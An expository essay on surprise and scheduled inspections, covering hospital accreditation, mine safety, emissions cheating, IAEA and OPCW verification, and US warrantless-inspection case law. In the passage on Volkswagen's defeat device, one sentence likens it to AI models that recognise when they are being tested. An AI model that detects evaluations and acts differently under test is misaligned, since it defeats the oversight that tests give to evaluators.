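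*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) found that the presence of inspectors matters a good deal. It covered 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits American hospitals, inspects them without warning every 18 to 36 months, for about a week each time. The study compared patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, who entered hospital during inspection weeks with those who entered in the three weeks before or after.

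Patients admitted in inspection weeks had a 30-day death rate of 7.03 percent, compared with 7.21 percent for those admitted in other weeks. After adjusting for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.22. That is equivalent to about 290 fewer deaths among the 244,787 admissions in inspection weeks, with a range from about 25 to 540. The gap was larger at major teaching hospitals, at 0.38 points.

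Hospitals don't choose the week of the inspection, so the comparison is close to a random experiment. When the researchers shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times, the real drop in deaths was larger than 99.5 percent of the drops they got by chance. They did not find out what staff did differently, and infections and the other safety measures they tracked did not change significantly.

Barnett and colleagues did not study announced inspections, so their results can't show what effect notice has. The results do suggest that surprise has limits, because staff can become more careful within minutes of hearing that an inspector is in the building. Even an unannounced inspector may therefore see better care than patients usually get. The improvement also disappeared after the inspectors left, and because inspections take up at most one week in 78, it does little for the average patient.

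Accreditors have adopted short-notice assessments without waiting for better evidence. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*, the protocol for a new Australian study, reports that after a trial in 2017 Australia made these assessments, with perhaps 48 hours' warning, mandatory for all its hospitals.

### How surprise fails

A legal ban on advance notice does not always prevent it. Warning mine operators of inspections was already illegal when an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners on 5 April 2010 (MSHA, 2012). According to Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA* (2012), the mine's superintendent, Gary May, later admitted conspiring to warn of inspections, falsify record books and alter the ventilation before inspectors could get underground. He testified that these practices had let the operator's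 violations go undetected.

Other mines continued to receive illegal warnings of inspections after the explosion. Two weeks later, when operators had every reason to expect scrutiny, MSHA inspected 57 coal mines, and at least two of them were warned, as ISHN's *Prior notice of federal inspectors on mine property prohibited* reported. In March 2012 a truck driver allegedly used citizens band radio to alert another West Virginia mine to an inspection, according to ISHN's *Illegal and advance notice of mine inspections still going on*. That inspection still led to 14 violations, including one for the warning.

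Inspectors can shorten the warning time by securing a mine's phones. Schmidt, writing for *International Coal News*, described visits to four mines where inspectors secured the phones and arrived on shifts when the crews would least expect them. Warnings can also spread in other ways. In India, Eban reports, hotel staff passed on FDA investigators' itineraries, and executives at different companies shared them in a WhatsApp group. Involving more people in arranging a visit increases the number who can leak it. An FDA official quoted in News India Times' *US Regulator Steps Up Surprise Inspections At Indian Drugmakers* said the agency previously had to coordinate inspections through local counterparts or health authorities.

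A site may also work out the date without a leak. American nursing homes get unannounced inspections, but federal law requires one at least every 15 months, with a statewide average of no more than 12. Suppose a state picks each home's next date at random from 9 to 15 months after the last one, for an average of 12. For nine months, unless someone complains, the home knows that nobody is coming. At the start of the tenth month, the chance of a visit within a month is one in six. If nobody has come after a year, the chance is one in three, and after 14 months a visit within the next month is certain. A home short of nurses could save money for most of the year and hire temporary staff towards the end. The state can prevent this by occasionally returning after a month or two, though this requires some extra inspections.

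Secrecy about the date doesn't help if the thing under inspection can detect the test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software in its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. The software detected tests from signals such as speed and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. When it detected a test, it ran the car's full pollution controls. On the road it scaled them back, and the car emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the US limit.

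The software could hide the cheating almost instantly, so an unannounced laboratory test would have given the same clean result as a scheduled one. Researchers at West Virginia University helped to expose the cheating by fitting cars with portable equipment and driving them on ordinary roads. Their test worked because the software treated it as normal driving. Evaluators face the same problem with AI models that recognise tests.

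### The costs of surprise

An inspector who arrives without warning may find that the people she needs aren't there. The safety representative was off duty when Norman reached the Silver Bay plant. The FDA still announces some domestic inspections to make sure the right records and staff will be available, although firms may not negotiate the date. The FDA's unannounced visits in India included one to a factory that had gone out of business and another to one that said it was not ready for inspection. In each case, investigators went to a different factory the next day.

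Surprise visits also interrupt work. In Medical Xpress' *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (2017), Jena called an inspection "an enormous fire drill for hospitals" and said the distraction could easily have harmed patients, though his study found the opposite. The Danish inspectors reported no sign that unannounced visits were more inconvenient than announced ones. Announced inspections can disrupt work too, because staff may spend months preparing for them.

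The danger to inspectors may be the problem that takes the most resources to address. FDA investigators abroad used to work mostly alone, but for safety the agency sends two on each unannounced visit in its current pilot. It also had 51 vacant posts for drug investigators in June 2024, about twice as many as in November 2021. An agency with enough staff for 100 solo visits can make only 50 in pairs, so each surprise visit must find twice as many defects to match the previous total. That is easy for defects that announced visits would miss entirely, such as a ventilation curtain that staff put back up before each one. But a site can't hide a badly designed building even with notice, so the agency would find half as many defects of that kind as before.

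Short notice avoids some of these drawbacks. With 48 hours' warning, a hospital can bring in the right managers and rearrange appointments, but it can't retrain its staff. The notice has to be shorter than the time needed to hide whatever the regulator most wants to find, so 48 hours may be suitable for inspecting a hospital's staff training but would be useless for checking methane monitors in a mine.

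Where a site has both kinds of violation, the regulator can make a surprise visit and schedule a second one. On the surprise visit, a small team first checks whatever the site could change within hours, such as alarms, ventilation and unfinished paperwork, and copies the records before anyone can rewrite them. Specialists come on an agreed date to examine the plant's design and interview the engineers. Staff can rehearse their answers in the meantime, but if they rewrite the records, the inspectors can compare the new versions with the copies.

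## Inspections of nuclear and chemical facilities

Nuclear and chemical inspectors already combine surprise visits with scheduled ones, under rules that often specify the notice period in hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations safety inspectors at power reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) polices the worldwide ban on chemical weapons. All three inspect plants whose owners have legitimate secrets, so their rules also cover what inspectors should not see.

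### Resident inspectors at American reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Inspections* (2014) requires the company to give a resident inspector a rent-free office at the plant, private enough that nobody can watch or overhear the inspector. The company must also provide "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once the inspector has shown identification and met the rules on security, radiation and personal safety. Staff at a power reactor may not tell anyone that an inspector has arrived or is present unless the inspector asks them to. CustomsMobile, a website that tracks federal regulations, showed the same rules in February 2026.

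The ban on announcements is there so that the crew in the control room does not hear that the inspector is on his way.

The word "immediate" has caused arguments. One reactor owner argued that it might have to call in an escort for an inspector who came unannounced at night, and that this "minor delay" did not break the rules. Several regional offices were concerned enough that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's lawyers issued guidance. Waiting for an escort adds to the warning time, even if the delay is unintentional. Giving inspectors the same access as employees avoids most of the problem.

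Someone also objected that this access amounted to the kind of warrantless search the Supreme Court had struck down in *Barlow's*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied that every company with a reactor licence or permit had consented in advance to lawful inspections. This consent is weak, since a company can withhold it only by staying out of the business, but the company at least knows the terms before it builds a reactor.

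An inspector who spends years at one plant may come to trust the people there and see the plant as they do. Regulators call the extreme form of this "capture". The NRC has traditionally limited it by moving inspectors to another plant after at most seven years, but it then loses the use of what they learned about the old one.

Rotating inspectors does not help when an independent-minded inspector sees a warning sign but doesn't understand it. In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found a hole roughly the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked from a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the high-pressure water inside.

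The corrosion had taken years, and the plant had resident inspectors throughout. The GAO found in 2004 that the inspectors had known about boric acid deposits on the lid and in clogged air filters, but had not realised that these could be signs of a serious problem. The company had also misled the NRC about the condition of the lid, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

In the deterrence condition, the inspection probability at Davis-Besse was 100 percent and the detection probability was close to zero. Surprise would not have helped detect such a lasting defect. The plant needed a specialist to examine the bare metal during a planned shutdown. Resident inspectors are still well placed to notice a disabled alarm or an exhausted night crew, so the accident is a reason to add specialist visits rather than withdraw the resident inspectors.

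### How the IAEA counts nuclear material

The IAEA can't put an inspector in every plant, so it relies heavily on bookkeeping. Most countries without nuclear weapons have accepted safeguards agreements based on the IAEA's model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The stated aim is to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in time, and to deter it by the risk of early detection. A significant quantity is roughly what a country would need for a first bomb, which the IAEA sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

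The operator keeps a ledger for each area of the plant. If an area starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships out 320, the ledger should show 480. If the operator measures everything and finds 478, the other 2 kilograms are "material unaccounted for". Small gaps are normal because no measurement is perfect. Inspectors compare the ledger with the reports the government has sent to the IAEA. They then pick items at random, using sampling calculations like those described earlier, and measure them independently. Between visits, cameras and seals help to show whether anyone has moved or opened the rest.

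Measurement error makes this harder at larger plants. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, an error of 0.1% is 8 kilograms, which is enough for a bomb.

Under the model agreement, inspectors on routine inspections may visit only "strategic points" agreed in advance and look at the records. An ordinary reactor may receive at most 50 inspector-days of routine inspection a year. The IAEA must normally give a week's notice, or 24 hours for plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and must say which places the inspectors will visit. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a slide presentation, calls these inspections "hardly 'surprising'".

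Most visits are announced, but the agreement also lets the IAEA make a portion of its routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling. The IAEA's practical guidance for governments (2014) describes inspectors arriving at the gate with a written notification and the operator admitting them under a procedure worked out beforehand. Some countries first had to change laws that required a government official to attend every inspection, because the official couldn't reach the plant in time. Switzerland's *Safeguards Ordinance of 4 June 2021* (droit-bilingue.ch, 2021) gives the operator two hours to let the inspectors in.

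At factories that make reactor fuel, the IAEA uses short-notice random inspections, usually with less than 48 or 24 hours' warning. The operator declares what has arrived and what is due to leave, normally every day and often through a secure electronic mailbox. It then has to keep those items on site for an agreed period, normally one to three working days. Because the IAEA picks its inspection dates at random, the operator commits to its figures before it knows whether anyone will check them, and can't quietly correct a false entry when the notice arrives. This partly solves Dresher's problem of the inspected party tampering with the pool, but an operator that has hidden a cylinder nearby might still be able to bring it back within a day.

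Unannounced inspections can also reduce the burden on a plant. The IAEA used to keep inspectors present whenever certain reactors moved spent fuel into dry storage. If the transfer equipment broke down, the inspectors might wait for days or weeks. The agency replaced this with cameras, mailbox declarations and unannounced visits. The change saved money for the inspectors and the operators, and operators no longer had to wait for an inspector before moving fuel.

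### Checking a centrifuge plant without learning its secrets

A centrifuge plant spins uranium gas at high speed to increase the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to less than 5 percent, while a bomb typically needs about 90 percent, and the same kind of machine can produce both. The design of the machines is secret for commercial reasons and because an inspector who learned how to build them could take that knowledge back to their own country.

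The model agreement lets a government protect the design by requesting a special accounting area around a commercially sensitive step in the process. Inspectors measure the uranium entering and leaving the area and don't need to see the machine inside.

However, checking the uranium records cannot reveal uranium that was never declared. An operator could feed in a secret supply, enrich it to weapons grade and remove it, and the accounts for the declared uranium would still balance. Inspectors therefore need some form of access to the enrichment hall.

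In the early 1980s the IAEA and several countries with centrifuge technology agreed on limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors may demand entry to the centrifuge hall a limited number of times a year, without warning, and the operator has two hours to admit them. They follow an agreed route and look for changes to the pipes that connect the centrifuges, since a plant making weapons-grade uranium would probably need different connections. Inspectors today can also wipe surfaces and send the samples to a laboratory, which may find particles of uranium enriched beyond the declared level.

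The two-hour delay works because staff can cover a sensitive machine in that time, but they can't re-plumb a hall full of centrifuges to hide a violation. Wherever a violation takes longer to hide than a secret, a regulator can set the notice period between the two times.

### Looking for undeclared sites

A government that wants nuclear weapons may prefer to build them at a site unknown to inspectors. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site where the IAEA had been checking declared material. The agency responded in 1997 with the model Additional Protocol, an optional agreement. Its principal aim is to provide assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones, according to an IAEA text reproduced by Iran Watch.

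The protocol, which appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), adds another kind of visit, called complementary access. The IAEA must normally give 24 hours' written notice and state its reasons. Inspectors already at a nuclear site for another purpose can ask to see any other place on the site with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. At one research reactor, inspectors gave written notice at a morning meeting on the second day of a visit and asked to see the waste treatment and storage buildings.

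The IAEA can ask for complementary access on a nuclear site without having a particular doubt to resolve, but it must choose places selectively and may not work through the whole declaration "mechanistically or systematically". At many other declared locations, such as factories that make centrifuge parts, it needs a question or an inconsistency to resolve, so those visits are for-cause. It can also ask to take environmental samples at a specific place the government never declared. If the government can't provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA without delay, at adjacent locations or by other means. If an American site refuses access, the government seeks an administrative warrant under federal rules reproduced by CustomsMobile.

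The IAEA reports that it gives one uranium mine more than 24 hours' notice because its inspectors have to charter a flight.

The protocol also provides for managed access, which means agreed ways for inspectors to verify a fact without seeing unrelated secrets. At one location with strict rules on photography, security staff walked round with the inspectors, helped them take the pictures they needed without showing sensitive objects, and then checked the pictures with them. A government may not use managed access to block work the IAEA must do to give credible assurance that nothing is undeclared.

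### Inspections under the chemical weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the possession and use of chemical weapons. Many chemicals with ordinary industrial uses can also go into weapons, so governments must declare the plants that make them, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) make routine visits to sites chosen by its staff. According to guidance from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, plants that handle the more dangerous dual-use chemicals get at least 48 hours' notice, while plants that make common industrial ones get 120 hours. The OPCW selects the latter group by weighted random draw. These inspections are suspicionless but announced. A plant could clean much of its equipment in five days, so visits with that much notice are probably better at confirming what a plant is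 built to make than at detecting what it made recently.

If one member suspects another of cheating, it can request a challenge inspection of any place on the other's territory, declared or not. These inspections happen at short notice but are for cause, because the requesting state has to specify its concern and supply the information behind it. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the timetable. The hours in this table run from the inspectors' arrival at the point of entry, usually an airport.

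| Latest time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW tells the state which site the team will inspect |
| 12 hours after | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after | The state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 hours after | The state delivers the team to the perimeter, where it can watch the exits and take air and soil samples |
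| 108 hours after | The state gives the team access inside the requested perimeter |

The last step takes so long because the two sides may spend up to 72 hours at the site negotiating the perimeter. If they can't agree, the state's proposed perimeter becomes final, but it must contain the whole area originally requested, so the state can't shrink the site by stalling. The state can still delay access, and inspectors may not get inside until five full days after it learned where they were going. For a declared facility, the state must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours and grant access after a briefing of at most three hours.

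The early hours are a weakness. With the minimum notice, a state doesn't have to start recording departing vehicles until 24 hours after it learns the location, and a lorry full of shells could be far away by then. Later, inspectors may check departing vehicles, but not people on foot or in private cars. A nerve agent production line would be much harder to remove, and cleaning up every trace of it would be harder still.

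Inside the site, the state manages the inspectors' access. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals relevant to the treaty. It may also offer random selective access, in which the inspectors enter only a given number of buildings of their choice. If they choose five of a site's 20 buildings at random, and only one building contains evidence of a violation, they have a 75 percent chance of missing it. Wherever the state withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it isn't hiding a violation.

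Governments can stop a challenge inspection only with broad agreement. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to block a request that it finds frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, according to *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The OPCW's *Executive Council* page confirms that blocking takes a three-quarters majority, which is 31 of the 41 members, and that neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both have seats, nine of the other 39 members can prevent a block by withholding their votes. If the council instead had to approve each inspection, it could stop one simply by failing to agree.

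### Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

No government has used this procedure in 29 years. This may be because it deters so well that nobody cheats, or because the downsides of making a request are too great for the accuser.

The deterrence explanation might be true of some countries, but it is hard to test, because there would be no inspections whether the deterrent worked perfectly or had no effect. It also can't fully explain the lack of inspections, because governments have publicly accused one another of violating the treaty without requesting one. Cuba, for instance, accused the United States of a breach at its Guantanamo Bay base.

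Syria is the clearest case of a suspected violator for which no state requested a challenge inspection. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, but the threat of inspection did not deter it from using chemical weapons. OPCW investigators later blamed its air force for attacks with sarin and chlorine. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition should have requested an inspection in April 2018 instead of launching airstrikes after the attack at Douma.

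A government has several reasons to hesitate before requesting an inspection. Its request must set out the information behind its concern, which could expose a spy or reveal what its satellites can detect. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused state removed the evidence on the first day, that state will claim to be innocent. The Executive Council then reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, and may consider making it pay part of the cost. The accused state can also demand an inspection in return.

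Governments also have less confrontational options than a challenge inspection. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) describes how the OPCW has dealt with many shortcomings through informal clarification and technical help, which worked well until the attacks in Syria. Many of those problems never needed a challenge inspection. For serious accusations, though, the political consequences of requesting an inspection seem to better explain why governments haven't done so. Those consequences also undermine deterrence, because a government that expects nobody to risk them will put the probability of an inspection near zero.

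### Consent by treaty

The usual justification for international inspections is that states have agreed to them. A government that signs a safeguards agreement gives up some control over its territory in return for evidence about its neighbours that it couldn't collect itself.

Routine inspections are also easier to accept because they don't imply an accusation. Under the model agreement, their frequency depends on factors such as the form of the nuclear material and the quality of the country's accounts. A government that thinks the IAEA is focusing too much on particular plants can ask for consultations. Japan and Germany have accepted these visits for decades without anyone taking them as an insult. A challenge inspection is an accusation by design, which may be the main reason that challenge inspections don't happen while routine ones are common.

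Treaty consent has limits. The government consents, but inspectors may enter a private company that did not, so domestic law has to protect the company. Obligations are also unequal, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises to accept the inspections that other members must accept. And a state can withdraw. In 1993 the IAEA asked North Korea for a special inspection, a type made for cause, because the agency's samples did not match the country's account of how much plutonium it had made. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision but left in 2003.

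### Inspections without trust in Iraq

After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council made inspections a condition of the ceasefire, so UN inspectors did not depend on Iraq's consent in the ordinary sense. That September, Iraqi forces held a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because they would not give back documents about the nuclear programme. Iraq later tried to keep inspectors out of eight "presidential sites", and in 1998 the UN agreed to send diplomats with the inspectors to those sites.

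Iraq accused the inspectors of spying, and it was partly right. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspection operation to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The inspectors had needed intelligence from governments to find hidden weapons, and many inspectors were on loan from those governments. That year the UN replaced the inspection body with one whose staff it employed directly.

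The new inspectors made more than 700 inspections between November 2002 and March 2003 and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and their own search found none either. The inspectors' results were accurate, but after years of Iraqi concealment, the American government did not accept them as proof. Better access could not have solved that problem, because finding nothing at the inspected sites cannot prove that nothing is hidden elsewhere.

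### Iran in late 2026

Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. That September, Iran and the IAEA agreed on how to resume inspections, and inspectors returned to several undamaged sites, according to Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*. A second war began on 28 February 2026. Since then, the IAEA has reported only one visit, to the Bushehr power plant in September.

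That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in 20 years. On 13 November the agency wrote that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency proposed that inspectors return in gradual steps. Two days later Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, refused access to the damaged sites until the war ends for good and Iran's conditions are met.

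Gharibabadi also suggested that the request was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). That suspicion is not absurd after Iraq, and managed access can't easily remove it. Shrouds and agreed routes work when inspectors don't need to see what the state wants to hide. But in Iran, the IAEA needs to know where the enriched uranium is and what survived the bombing, and anyone planning another strike would need the same information.

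The agency last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent at 440.9 kilograms as of 13 June 2025, enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Nobody outside Iran has verified the stock since that date. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that a failure to verify is not evidence of diversion, and Iran maintains that it has kept to its obligations. But material accountancy depends on an unbroken record, so returning inspectors would have to rebuild the inventory partly from Iran's own statements.

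Inspectors would also have to find one of Iran's enrichment plants, because the IAEA still doesn't know exactly where it is. Iran declared the new facility, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the attacks began first.

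## When US law lets inspectors enter a business without a warrant

Unlike a government that has signed an inspection treaty, an American business usually hasn't agreed to let inspectors in. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses, as it does private homes, from unreasonable searches. Since 1967 the US Supreme Court has generally required inspectors to have a warrant if the owner won't admit them. The Court has made an exception for a few trades, and judges still disagree about which others qualify.

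### Homes and warehouses

During a routine annual inspection of a San Francisco apartment building, the manager told the inspector that a ground-floor tenant, Roland Camara, was living there in breach of the building's permit. Camara refused to let the inspector in without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. The Supreme Court sided with Camara in 1967. Hartz (2024), in *Johnson v. Smith*, a federal appeals court opinion that reviews the whole line of cases, explains that the Court did so because, without a warrant, a tenant can't tell whether the law calls for an inspection of his home, how far the inspector may go, or whether the inspector has any authority.

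In *Camara v. Municipal Court*, the Supreme Court settled on an administrative warrant, which needs only a neutral inspection plan. Requiring evidence against Camara's own rooms would have ended routine inspections. Inspectors can still enter without a warrant in an emergency.

In a companion case, *See v. City of Seattle*, the Court applied the same rule to a warehouse whose owner had turned away a fire inspector.

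### Liquor and guns

The exceptions began with a case about liquor. While a guest at a party run by a New York catering firm, a federal agent noticed a possible violation of the liquor tax laws. Agents later returned and asked the firm's president to open a locked storeroom. When he refused, one of them broke the lock, and they took bottles they suspected the firm had refilled illegally.

In *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), the Court held that Congress could allow liquor inspections without a warrant. Congress had done so as early as 1791, the year the states ratified the Fourth Amendment. But the search in this case was unlawful because agents broke a lock to carry it out, and the law in force only let the government fine a dealer who refused entry.

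Federal control of guns had a much shorter history. In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), a Treasury agent and a police officer visited a pawnbroker who had a federal licence to sell sporting weapons. The pawnbroker unlocked his storeroom after the agent told him the law required no warrant, and they found two sawn-off rifles that his licence did not cover.

The Court upheld this search, largely because of what the previous chapters called concealment time. An owner can't easily hide or repair a building-code violation at short notice, but a gun dealer can carry a rifle out of the back door. For inspections to deter dealers, the Court wrote, "unannounced, even frequent, inspections are essential". It thought that requiring a warrant could easily hinder such inspections, and that a warrant that let inspectors choose the time, scope and frequency of their visits would give the dealer little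 protection.

The Court also pointed out that the pawnbroker had chosen a licensed trade knowing that inspectors would come. The government sent every dealer a copy of the relevant laws each year, so, unlike Camara, he didn't have to guess at the limits of an inspector's powers.

### Ordinary workplaces

The Department of Labor claimed a similar power over nearly every workplace, but the Court rejected that claim in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). Unlike a gun dealer, who enters a trade with unusually heavy oversight, Barlow's was a plumbing and electrical firm that followed the same wage and hours laws as everyone else. The Court did not think that following those laws meant the firm had given up its privacy. It also objected that the law let inspectors decide almost freely whom to search and when.

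The government argued that a firm could turn an inspector away and fix its violations while he sought a warrant. The Court replied that the inspector could get a warrant before visiting, in an ex parte proceeding where the judge hears only from the government. The Court also expected most firms to let inspectors in without a warrant.

An inspector who needs a warrant can therefore still surprise a site, as long as he gets the warrant before anyone there knows about the visit. If he waits until he is refused entry, staff have time to switch a methane monitor back on while he goes to a judge. The drawback of getting warrants first is the paperwork, since MSHA would need nearly 20,000 a year at the rate of mandatory mine inspections in fiscal years 2018 to 2021.

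### Mines

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) doesn't need a warrant to inspect mines, because of *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981). In that case, a federal inspector came to check whether a stone quarry had corrected violations from an earlier visit, and the company's president refused to admit him without a warrant. The Supreme Court sided with the inspector.

The main difference from *Barlow's* was that the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 gave inspectors little discretion. The Act specifies the minimum number of visits to every mine and how often inspectors must return to gassy ones. Inspectors must also follow up on violations and come immediately if a miner reports a dangerous condition. Because the safety standards are detailed, the operator knows what inspectors will check. He also knows that they will come and why, but the Act forbids anyone to tell him when.

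In *Dewey* the Court warned that it might object to warrantless inspections so "random, infrequent, or unpredictable" that the owner has no real expectation of them. Regulators can still follow the game theorists' advice to choose dates at random, because an owner can expect inspections without being able to predict their dates. A regulator that inspected a random 1 percent of sites each year would probably have a weaker legal case, because most owners would never see an inspector in their careers.

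If an operator refuses entry, the inspector may not force his way in. The government has to ask a court for an order, and the operator can raise any special privacy concerns there. The government can still penalize the operator for refusing. In *Dewey*, it had assessed a $1,000 penalty, according to Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases*.

The quarry company also argued that the industry had no long tradition of oversight, because the federal government had regulated quarries only since 1966. The Court accepted that an industry's regulatory history often matters but refused to make it the only test. If it were, the Court reasoned, a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never qualify for warrantless inspection, however carefully Congress designed the programme.

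### Junkyards and the three-part test

At about noon on 17 November 1982, five plainclothes police officers walked into Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn. They asked for his licence to dismantle vehicles and for his "police book", a record of the cars and parts he had taken in. He had neither. The officers copied down serial numbers from cars and parts in the yard, checked them, found that some of the items were stolen, and arrested him.

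In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the search and set out the test that courts still use. A court first asks whether the business belongs to a closely regulated industry, meaning one so heavily regulated that its owners can expect little privacy from inspectors. If it does, a warrantless inspection is reasonable when it meets all three conditions in the table.

| Condition | Mines | Junkyards |
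|---|---|---|
| A substantial government interest lies behind the regulation | Mining is among the most hazardous industries in the country | Car theft was rising in New York, and junkyards were the main market for stolen cars and parts |
| Warrantless inspections are necessary to the scheme | Having to get a warrant might alert operators, who could then hide violations | Stolen cars and parts pass through a yard quickly |
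| The law provides an adequate substitute for a warrant | Congress set a minimum number of visits to every mine and required detailed safety standards | Police may come only in business hours and examine only the required records and the vehicles and parts they cover |

To meet the third condition, the law must serve two functions of a warrant by making clear to owners that inspections will happen and how far they extend, and by limiting the inspectors' discretion.

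Mines easily meet the first and third parts of the test. The case for the second is weaker, because the Court had held in *Barlow's* that inspectors can preserve surprise by getting an ex parte warrant, and a judge can issue one for a mine as easily as for a plumbing firm. In *Dewey* the Court deferred to Congress, which had concluded that a warrant requirement would seriously hamper enforcement in mines.

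The case for warrantless junkyard inspections is weakest on the third part of the test. New York's law set no number of visits, and the record did not show why police had picked Burger's yard. The U.S. Supreme Court held that whether a law fixed the number of visits was only one factor, since the gun law in *Biswell* hadn't done so either.

The Court described closely regulated businesses as a case of "special need". Under the special needs doctrine, officials may make some searches without suspicion when the searches serve a purpose beyond ordinary crime control. The Court later extended similar reasoning to drug tests for railway workers.

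### Brennan's dissent

Justice Brennan thought the majority had made warrantless inspection the rule rather than the exception. New York City also licensed bowling alleys, laundries, locksmiths and coffeehouses, often under stricter conditions than junkyards. He argued that if registering, paying a fee and keeping a book made a trade closely regulated, few businesses in the city would fall outside that category. He also argued that the state couldn't cite the inspections themselves as proof of close regulation, because it could then justify any inspection simply by requiring it.

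He also found nothing in the law that could replace a warrant. The law set no minimum or maximum number of visits and gave police no guidance on choosing yards. The officers had copied serial numbers from a wheelchair and a walker, which are not vehicle parts. He added that if surprise was essential, the police could get a warrant ex parte, without notifying the owner.

Brennan's most serious objection was that the police had used an inspection to look for evidence of crime without probable cause. Burger had already admitted to having no licence and no book, which broke every rule in the inspection scheme, so there was nothing left for the officers to find except crimes. The majority answered that a state may fight car theft through both regulation and criminal law. It said that ending the inspection after Burger's admission would help dishonest dealers who kept no records.

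Brennan seems to have the stronger argument. If Burger's admission gave the officers probable cause, some of them could have watched the yard while the others asked a judge for a warrant, and a dealer would have gained nothing by lacking records. Justice Marshall joined the whole dissent, and Justice O'Connor joined everything except the part about crime.

### Hotels and precompliance review

Los Angeles required hotels to record details such as their guests' names, cars and payment methods, and to show the register to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused could face six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015).

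The rule's main defect was its lack of precompliance review, a chance for owners to have a neutral decision-maker examine an inspection demand before they face a penalty for refusing it. Police could arrest owners on the spot for refusing.

The review can be simple. An officer could fill in an administrative subpoena, a written demand for records that requires no probable cause. An owner who suspected harassment could ask an administrative judge to cancel it, and an officer who reasonably suspected tampering could guard the register until the hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court expected few owners to object.

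An officer can guard a hotel's guest register while waiting for review, but while an inspector waits at the gate of a coal mine, a crew half an hour away can rehang a ventilation curtain. An ex parte warrant suits the mine better because a judge reviews it before the visit, and the Court confirmed in *Patel* that police could still use one.

The city also argued that hotels were closely regulated. The Court answered that in 45 years it had recognised only four such industries: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. It said that hotels had to hold licences, collect taxes and meet sanitary standards, but so did many other businesses, and that running a hotel posed no clear and significant risk to the public.

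The Court added that the rule would have failed even if hotels were a closely regulated industry, partly because nothing limited which hotels the police could choose. New York's junkyard law had given police about as much freedom. The Court did not overrule *Burger*, but it gave Brennan's complaint about discretion much more weight in 2015 than it had in 1987.

Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought that inspecting a motel's guest register was plainly reasonable. Smugglers had used motels to hold migrants for ransom, and he argued that spot checks deter such crimes by ensuring that motels identify their guests. The checks also gave police no access to private areas.

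### The spread to other trades

Lower courts have applied the exception much more broadly than the Supreme Court. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that challenges warrantless inspections, lists 18 trades that lower courts have treated as closely regulated. They include barbers, day-care centres, funeral homes, banks, taxidermists and people who sell rabbits for research. The firm complains that judges have stretched a narrow exception for the sake of government efficiency. It is now helping an Ohio taxidermist who was threatened with jail after he asked a wildlife officer to get a warrant.

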